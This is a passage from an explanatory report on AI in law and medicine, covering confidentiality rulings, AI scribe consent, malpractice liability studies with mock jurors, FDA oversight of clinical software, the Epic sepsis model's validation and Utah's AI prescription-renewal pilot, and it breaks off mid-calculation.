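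Tillman gave no certificate. He kept the files in a folder on his own computer and let Codex, OpenAI's agent, use the folder for the case. "Nothing has been uploaded," he told Airbnb's lawyers, though he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert's report. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them.

That fits how such agents usually work. The file stays on the user's drive, but the agent sends the text it reads to an LLM on the provider's servers. Wieland's interpretation also covers files that the agent could have opened but did not. This is stricter but easier to enforce, because Airbnb could not see what Codex had read.

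Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his AI tools could not access it, and made him pay Airbnb's costs for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the documents he had drafted with it. He may still take his objections to a district judge.

Tillman had a business-level ChatGPT account, but he said he could not vouch for the provider's storage and backups. A law firm that signs such a certificate needs its provider's assurance about both. It should also give an AI agent access to only one case folder at a time, because access to a shared drive could expose every client's files.

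### Medical privacy and recording

In the United States, the rules for contracts with AI companies are more detailed in medicine than in law. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a clinic must sign a business associate agreement before it shares patients' information with a company that works on its behalf. The agreement limits how the company may use the information, requires it to protect the information and report breaches, and binds its subcontractors. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible. A doctor who pastes an identifiable patient's history into a personal chatbot account usually has no such agreement and is probably breaking the law.

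Lawyers have no equivalent statute and rely mainly on professional rules, such as the duty in Opinion 512 to get a client's informed consent before using a tool that learns from what the lawyer types.

An AI company that signs a business associate agreement may still be able to train on patient data. The agreement can allow the company to remove identifying details, and HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified information. A clinic that wants its patients' visits kept out of training has to put that in the contract. HIPAA also generally does not apply when patients describe their own symptoms to a consumer chatbot.

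HIPAA does not require a patient's written authorisation for an AI scribe used in treatment. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, so the doctor's consent can be enough. But California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleged that a clinic had used Abridge's AI scribe to record his appointment without asking him, and that his medical note falsely stated he had agreed. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on these allegations. A clinician can guard against such a dispute by asking for consent before the recording starts and again once it is running, so that the audio contains the patient's answer.

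The scribe company's legal position may depend on whether its contract lets it use recordings for its own purposes. A company that can do so looks more like an outsider listening in than like a tape recorder, which is just the doctor's equipment. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a case about AI that monitored customer service calls, a federal judge let a claim under California's privacy law proceed partly because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its models. Makers of general notetaking tools face similar suits. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes claims that Otter.ai trained its software on users' conversations and that Granola's tool joined video calls without participants' knowledge.

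### What a client can safely tell a chatbot

A general question, such as how long people in Texas have to sue over a car accident, carries little risk because it reveals almost nothing. But describing the accident and admitting to looking at a phone creates a record that an opponent may try to get.

The rulings give the most support to people preparing their own civil case, but only for work done because of a lawsuit they are in or expect. A chat from before the dispute, such as one asking how to word an invoice, would probably not qualify. They should keep the other side's confidential documents out of the tool unless the protective order clearly allows it.

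Someone who has a lawyer should ask the lawyer before using a chatbot on the case, and should not paste the lawyer's advice into one. A lawyer who wants the client to use AI can choose a tool with suitable terms and give the instruction in writing, which strengthens the argument for privilege but does not guarantee that it will succeed. Anyone under criminal investigation should assume that prosecutors could read anything they type into a chatbot.

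Deleting earlier chats is risky, because a person who expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish them for destroying it. The client should tell the lawyer that the chats exist. To prepare for a first meeting, the client can write private notes intended for the lawyer. Rakoff distinguished such notes from Heppner's documents because Heppner had shared his with Claude first.

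## Who is liable when AI-assisted advice does harm?

The professional is usually liable for negligent advice, whether or not AI helped produce it, and the employer often shares that liability. Patients and clients can also sue the company that made the software, but its contracts may pass the cost back to the hospital or law firm. Courts have decided few such cases. In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if AI had found it.

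### What a patient has to prove

Suppose AI marks a small spot on a chest scan. The radiologist looks at it, takes it for an old scar and reports the scan as normal. A year later, another doctor diagnoses lung cancer in the same place. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to establish five things:

- Duty: the radiologist owed this patient reasonable care. Agreeing to read the scan creates that duty.
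- Standard of care: what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done with the same images and the same AI mark.
- Breach: the radiologist fell below that standard. Overruling AI is not a breach in itself, but it may be one if a careful radiologist would have ordered another test.
- Causation: an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome.
- Loss: the patient suffered harm, such as harsher treatment, lost income or a shorter life.

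A claim can fail on causation even when the mistake is obvious. If a patient had only a 40% chance of survival even with prompt treatment, the family gets no compensation for the death under the traditional rule, though some American states compensate for the lost chance.

Now suppose the AI wrongly marks nothing and the radiologist agrees. The patient has to prove the same five things. The AI's result does not excuse missing an obvious tumour, because the radiologist's job was to read the scan. However, that result may help to show that the tumour was hard to see.

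When a radiologist is sued, American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an expert the court appoints (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Hindsight can mislead both juries and judges. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out. They would probably find it even harder if an AI tool had marked the abnormality at the time.

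Clients who sue their lawyers must prove the same things, but proving causation often requires a "trial within a trial" to show that the original case would have gone better without the mistake. To win compensation for the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, Roberto Mata would have to show that a genuine argument could have overcome the time limit on his claim.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

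Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects such judgements in a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 members of the public, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

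| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist clearly fared worse after overruling an AI that had correctly flagged a problem. In the brain bleed case, doing so raised the share of people who sided with the patient by nearly 17 percentage points compared with the version without AI. Agreeing with an AI that had wrongly found nothing made no significant difference in either case, so following AI did not in itself protect the radiologist.

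In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people assume AI gets everything right. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The changes in the lung cancer case were smaller and, with roughly 136 people in each group, could be due to chance.

The false alarm rate may not have justified leniency. Far fewer than half of all head scans show a bleed, so a flag that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again. A patient's lawyer could make that point in a real trial, but these participants heard no lawyers or experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors. The differences between the versions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

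In a follow-up with 282 people, the same team tested whether a change in working practice would help. AI had again found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. This comparison does not separate the effect of a second reading from that of forming a view before seeing the AI result. It is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

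Reading a scan twice might protect the radiologist from liability without helping the patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's did no better than those who saw GPT-4's first. A second reading also takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI in screening.

### Following unusual treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 American adults and did not find an effect that some legal scholars had expected. They had expected the law to discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. Everyone read about a doctor who used a hospital's usual AI system when treating ovarian cancer. The doctor gave either a standard or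 a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, either following or rejecting the AI's advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dose given | Dose AI recommended | 1,202 American adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
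| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points more reasonable for following the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave. They added 0.29 points for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, these two effects nearly cancelled out, so participants judged a doctor who followed the advice about as reasonable as one who rejected it. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice.

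The study used a single cancer scenario, and participants rated reasonableness but did not reach a verdict. It still suggests that doctors have little legal reason to automatically reject unusual AI advice.

### Why liability can push doctors both ways

A doctor who expects juries to punish disagreement with AI has a reason to follow it even when it is probably wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the radiology studies, says that if you disagree with AI and are wrong, "this will be used against you" (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Doctors may also protect themselves by ordering another scan after every flag, which gives patients extra cost and worry. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein has the same concern.

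Other physicians may avoid AI because a lawyer could show a jury what it flagged. The American Medical Association told the White House that concerns about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. In its 2026 survey, clear liability rules were among physicians' top regulatory priorities.

Avoiding AI may be a mistake even for a doctor who cares only about lawsuits, since AI can also prevent the errors that lead to them. Suppose 100 missed brain bleeds reach court and juries decide as the mock jurors did. Without AI, radiologists would lose about 56 of the cases. If AI cut the number of misses to 77, they would still lose about 56, even if they had overruled a correct flag in all 77. So radiologists would lose no more cases with AI if it prevented at least 23% of misses. This assumes that flagged and unflagged misses are equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, which may be too optimistic.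 The Swedish screening trial found only about 12% fewer interval cancers, and that difference may have been due to chance.

### Whether not using AI could be negligent

An AMA brief on state policy raises the question of what liability physicians might face for not using AI, as well as for using it. The standard of care changes as practice does, so a tool that is optional today could become expected. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned their crews, even though most tugs had none. Courts usually give common practice more weight in medical cases than that court did.

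A patient's argument would be strongest where good trials show that an AI tool has a benefit, the tool is affordable and most of the doctor's colleagues use it. Breast screening comes closest, but researchers do not yet know whether AI reduces deaths. The argument is much weaker for general diagnostic advice, since the Kenyan trial found no clear benefit to patients.

It would be hard to call a lawyer negligent for writing a sound brief without AI. A lawyer who missed a decisive case that any standard research tool would have found is more exposed to a negligence claim, but a conventional database search might also have found the case.

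### How the employer and the vendor share the cost

A hospital or law firm is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an unsuitable tool or failing to train staff. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital responsible for their mistakes.

A claim against the vendor may rest on negligence or on product liability, which covers harm caused by defective products. The patient might argue that the vendor designed the software badly or failed to warn of a known weakness. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A revised European Union directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Vendors can argue in their defence that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for deciding on the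 patient's care.

Contracts then determine who finally pays. A vendor may cap what it owes the hospital, or include an indemnity clause that makes the hospital cover the vendor's losses. The patient did not sign that contract and can usually still sue the vendor. But if a court orders the vendor to pay $1 million, the clause may let the vendor recover that money from the hospital. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's 2026 liability framework targets such clauses. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) argues that vendors should offer real indemnities of their own and define clearly what their products are for.

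Lawyers have much less freedom than software companies to limit their liability. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer and client may not agree in advance to limit the lawyer's liability for malpractice unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A law firm can therefore owe a client the full loss from an AI error but recover little from the vendor.

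### Insurance

It is unclear how many malpractice insurers exclude AI-related claims or charge more to cover them, but insurers are willing to cover at least some of the risk. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance.

Ordinary insurance terms can still leave gaps. Many professional policies do not cover liability that the insured took on by contract, so a clinic that agreed to indemnify a vendor might have to pay itself. Before adopting an AI tool, a professional should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers advice prepared with the tool and any indemnity promised to the vendor.

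### What courts have decided so far

Medicine still has few precedents, according to Bettelheim. One of the closest cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023 and involved screening software rather than an LLM. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015, months after his father died at 56. The clinic used the software with up to 31 tests meant to help detect early heart and blood vessel problems. Sampson later died, and his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

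The court's opinion, published by FindLaw, includes a description of the software as a screening program, not a diagnostic one, that left treatment to the medical staff. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Many AI vendors say much the same about their products, so they may rely on the same defence.

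The small number of court decisions is a poor measure of the harm AI has done, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest can take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in one Illinois county, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. LLMs have been in wide use for only about four years. But radiologists have used image-reading programs since the late 1990s, so delay cannot fully explain the shortage of decisions.

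In law, the best-documented cases concern court sanctions and professional discipline, not compensation for clients. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other violations, including neglect of clients' matters. A suspension protects future clients without compensating earlier ones. It is unclear how many clients have sued their lawyers over AI errors.

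### Whether developers and hospitals should bear more

In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. A small company may otherwise be unable to pay a large award.

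The best argument for this is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. A triage program might rank a patient as low priority without the doctor knowing, or recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Holding the doctor liable for such an error does nothing to prevent it. The developer can correct a fault for every hospital at once, and the hospital can choose a different product. The public may not agree, however. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

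The counterargument is that the professional is often the last person able to stop a mistake. A radiologist can examine the spot an AI tool marked, and a lawyer can read the case it cited. Protecting them from liability for errors they could have caught would give them less reason to check. The AMA also represents physicians, who would benefit from the change. Patients, however, might find it harder to win compensation, because proving a defect in an AI model may require the developer's records and costly technical experts, whereas a malpractice claim concerns what a competent doctor would have done.

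A sensible division of liability would depend on whether the professional could realistically have caught the error. The AMA's condition that the physician used the product as intended only partly achieves this, because the vendor usually defines the intended use. If the vendor tells doctors to verify every output independently, a doctor who relied on a wrong output may not have used the product as intended, even if no practical check would have exposed the mistake. Lawmakers could require developers to show that the checks they demand are feasible in ordinary practice. They could also let an injured patient recover the full amount from any party at fault, leaving the doctor, hospital and vendor to divide the cost among themselves.

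## Who checks the tools before and during use?

Regulators review some medical AI before doctors can use it, but American rules exempt many tools on the assumption that a clinician can check the advice. Hospitals have to find out for themselves whether a tool works on their patients, and many don't. Lawyers can generally use any AI tool without a regulator's approval, because bar rules hold the lawyer responsible for the result.

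### What a check has to establish

Assurance is the testing, approval and monitoring that give grounds for relying on a tool. A good score in the developer's own test is not enough, because a hospital also needs to know whether the tool works with its equipment, on the patients it treats and in the hands of its staff. British hospitals that tried Google's mammography system on new scans first had to reset its threshold. A law firm needs to know whether a research tool covers the courts where the firm appears.

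An update can make earlier test results obsolete. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 made more citation errors than an earlier version of GPT-4o. A firm that relied on tests of its drafting tool with the older model would have underestimated the risk of these errors after switching to GPT-5.1.

### The sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Sánchez reports that an outside test later found an area under the curve of only 0.63.

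The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. With an AUC of 0.63, the model ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

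The AUC alone doesn't show how many alerts are false, because that also depends on the score that triggers an alert and on how common sepsis is. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research in which the model, at standard settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases and was right in 12% of its alerts. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 70 develop sepsis, it would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

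*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own tests at three sites found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but pooling outside studies gave 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

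One possible reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can look accurate by detecting that suspicion without providing any new information.

Several checks that might have exposed the problem were missing or late. The model was proprietary, and hospitals commonly switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients. The first large outside test appeared in 2021. It was only in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance naming sepsis predictors among the tools it should regulate as medical devices, TechTarget reported.

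Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, but the results still differed between them:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
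|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

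The table also leaves out some patients. The second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Where the FDA draws the line

The current American line between regulated devices and other decision support comes from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency reads the law. Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

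- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

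The FDA generally expects such software to offer options. Under the 2026 guidance, however, it does not plan to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance illustrates the limits with pairs of similar tools:

| FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | FDA oversight applies |
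|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Finds the abnormality in the image itself |

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces a list of examples that classifies a sepsis alarm as a device because it supports an urgent decision. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte sees the new guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

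### Whether a busy clinician can review the advice

The FDA does not apply the exemption to urgent tasks, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice and automation bias increases under pressure. For other tasks, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software flag missing patient information.

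Even a routine appointment can leave no time for review. The average active user of OpenEvidence, a medical evidence search service, sent nearly 40 queries a month. If a doctor read three sources per answer, for four minutes each, reviewing every answer would take about eight hours a month. Many of the questions also fall outside the doctor's specialty.

Showing the sources can even make matters worse. In the study of 46 physicians, those who started with the right answer were much more likely to switch to the LLM's wrong answer if it came with a citation.

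The assumption that professionals can check a tool's output is reasonable for simple tools. A doctor can confirm a warning that two drugs interact by reading the drugs' labels. The assumption is much weaker for an LLM that suggests a diagnosis from a dozen symptoms, because the doctor can read the cited guideline but can't see how the model applied it to the patient.

The legal condition covers what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not what they actually do with it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice. A more convincing test would measure how well clinicians tell right advice from wrong when working at normal speed.

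### Evidence search tools and AI scribes

The FDA's examples of unregulated functions include matching a patient's details to guidelines or journal articles, so most medical evidence search probably falls outside device regulation. However, the FDA assesses each function separately rather than the product as a whole. A function in the same service that analysed a scan report and directed an emergency doctor to start a particular stroke drug would be a device.

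The guidance doesn't mention AI scribes. A scribe that only drafts a note makes no recommendation, and the FDA lists patient summaries among its examples of functions it doesn't regulate. If a scribe also suggests diagnoses, that function has to meet all four conditions.

MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman, who says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers focus on administrative work or on applying established guidelines. Summarising research and drafting notes were the two most common uses in the American Medical Association survey, so doctors probably use LLMs mostly in products that the FDA has not reviewed.

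FDA authorisation doesn't prove that an AI device improves patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested just three for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some devices need less evidence than others. Software that measures a bone on an X-ray, for example, may only have to measure it correctly.

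### How the FDA might regulate generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A device with generative AI is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on possible approaches in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency would judge risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting by itself, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. One idea is to assess the software's competence somewhat like a doctor's, through examinations, supervision and public reporting.

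The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This approach would bring useful tools to patients sooner and could reveal problems that no laboratory test would find. It would also expose the first patients to more risk, and would work only if someone measured results and withdrew products that performed badly.

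Updates are particularly difficult to check because many products run on another company's LLM. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices get certain planned changes approved in advance. For LLMs, it asked how a device maker could use contracts and technical controls to detect changes to the underlying model. The LLM's developer could also give the FDA confidential information about the model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

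The paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Developers do know more about the model, but only the hospital can see how it performs on the hospital's patients.

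### The European Union and England

The European Union's medical device rules already cover much of this software. A program that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. EU law has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and designing for human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices that need a notified body. In the meantime, those devices still have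 to meet the medical device rules.

England treats AI scribes more strictly than the United States does. Under NHS England guidance from April 2025, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes probably isn't. The supplier of a summarising scribe has to register it with the medicines and devices regulator, and the hospital or practice has to assess its safety before using it. But for devices in the lowest risk class, the supplier generally declares that the product meets the rules, and no outside body tests it.

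### What hospitals check themselves

A careful hospital first runs a new tool without acting on its scores. Staff compare the scores with what happened to the patients, choose a threshold for alerts and decide who will respond to them. The hospital then introduces the tool in one department, tracks its errors and keeps a way to switch it off.

Many hospitals do less than this. A survey by Nong and colleagues (2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

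Small hospitals may not have enough patients to run a useful test. If a model catches around 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 370 cases to estimate that share to within five percentage points. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, that means about 20,500 visits. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need about four years, and Epic might have replaced the model by then. Small hospitals could pool their results or use tests by similar hospitals, though neither would show exactly how the tool performs at each hospital.

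Monitoring a tool in use brings a different problem, because its alerts change what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. It could also lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, and so appear to be a false alarm. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests that neither effect was large in that study.

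In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on AI. It recommends formal oversight of AI, local testing, continued monitoring, staff training and protection of patients' data. It also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety incidents confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but that duty doesn't cover software that isn't regulated as a medical device. Any reporting system misses errors that nobody notices, such as a symptom left out of a scribe's note.

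Responsibility for checking AI tools is not always clear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that "that's not always happening". In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians said validation of safety and effectiveness was important for adopting AI, and 85% wanted to be consulted on or responsible for its adoption in their practice.

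Academic hospitals also build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for these models, so that the models are neither unregulated nor treated as commercial devices. Separate rules could suit a model used only in the hospital that built it. If other hospitals adopt the model, the sepsis model's history suggests they should test it again.

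### Law: supervising the lawyer, not the tool

Legal research software has no equivalent of the FDA, so oversight rests on lawyers' own duties of competence and verification. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, managers at law firms must also set policies on AI and supervise how others use it. Bar associations publish guidance and run training, but they don't generally certify AI products. Some regulators have approved AI-based legal services, but these approvals determine who may serve the public, not which tools a lawyer may use.

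Similarly, the EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps a judge research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool.

Large firms fill some of the gap by running pilots and keeping lists of approved products. They usually check security first, and a vendor may offer an auditor's report on its security controls, but that report doesn't show whether the tool describes court decisions correctly. The New Jersey public defenders who tried 100 queries on their own briefs did something closer to a hospital's local test.

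A lawyer working alone can learn little from a short trial. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, someone who tries 50 questions has about a 60% chance of seeing no such error. Independent benchmarks use more questions, but vendors have been able to decline to take part in the best-known one or withdraw before publication.

### Whether tools should need approval

The case for approval is that one competent test could protect thousands of clients who can't judge the tool and whose lawyers can't afford to test it. The test would also find errors before they reached a client. Today, a lawyer may learn about a fault from an opponent or a judge, and faults in contracts and private advice may go unnoticed for years.

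The case against regulatory approval is that a legal tool's accuracy depends on the question, the court and the date, and an approval could be out of date after the next update. Lawyers might check less carefully if a regulator had endorsed the product. The cost of approval could keep small companies out of the market. Approval would also not cover ChatGPT, the most popular tool among Texas lawyers who use AI, unless the regulator assessed general chatbots as well as specialist products.

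Approval can also be weak. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 AI scribes even though all of them had made mistakes in its tests.

Approval before use makes most sense where a professional can't check the output in time, as with a sepsis alarm. Lawyers can usually open the cases that legal research tools cite, so mandatory public testing would suit those tools better. An independent tester could buy access like any other customer, keep its questions secret, repeat the test after major updates and publish the errors by type and court. Bar associations could pay for this from members' fees and list as untested any product whose maker refused access.

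## What happens when no professional reviews each answer?

Regulators have let only a few services make medical or legal decisions without a professional reviewing each one, and those services do narrow tasks. The best evidence is for software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Utah plans to let an AI service renew prescriptions by itself, but a doctor had to approve every renewal in the first months of the pilot. Such services could help people who have no doctor or lawyer, but it is unclear how many users lack one and how many would otherwise have seen a professional.

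### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The American company Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and a service that connects patients with doctors by video. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah that allows its AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement is part of a state programme, often called a regulatory sandbox, that lets Utah temporarily suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product.

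Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, or against doctors merely because their names appear on those renewals. The company also doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient. Other laws still apply, and injured patients can still sue. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

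A renewal costs the patient $4 and lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The list of about 190 medicines includes drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient opens an account, acknowledges that they are dealing with AI and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the details and compares them with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions.
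3. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a doctor too.

### What a run of correct renewals can show

Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The signed agreement is looser because it counts the first 250 patients and the next 1,000 across all medicines, rather than in each group. Monthly checks of 5% to 10% of renewals follow.

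Suppose the doctors find no errors in 250 reviews. If the true error rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be that high. For large numbers of reviews there is a shortcut:

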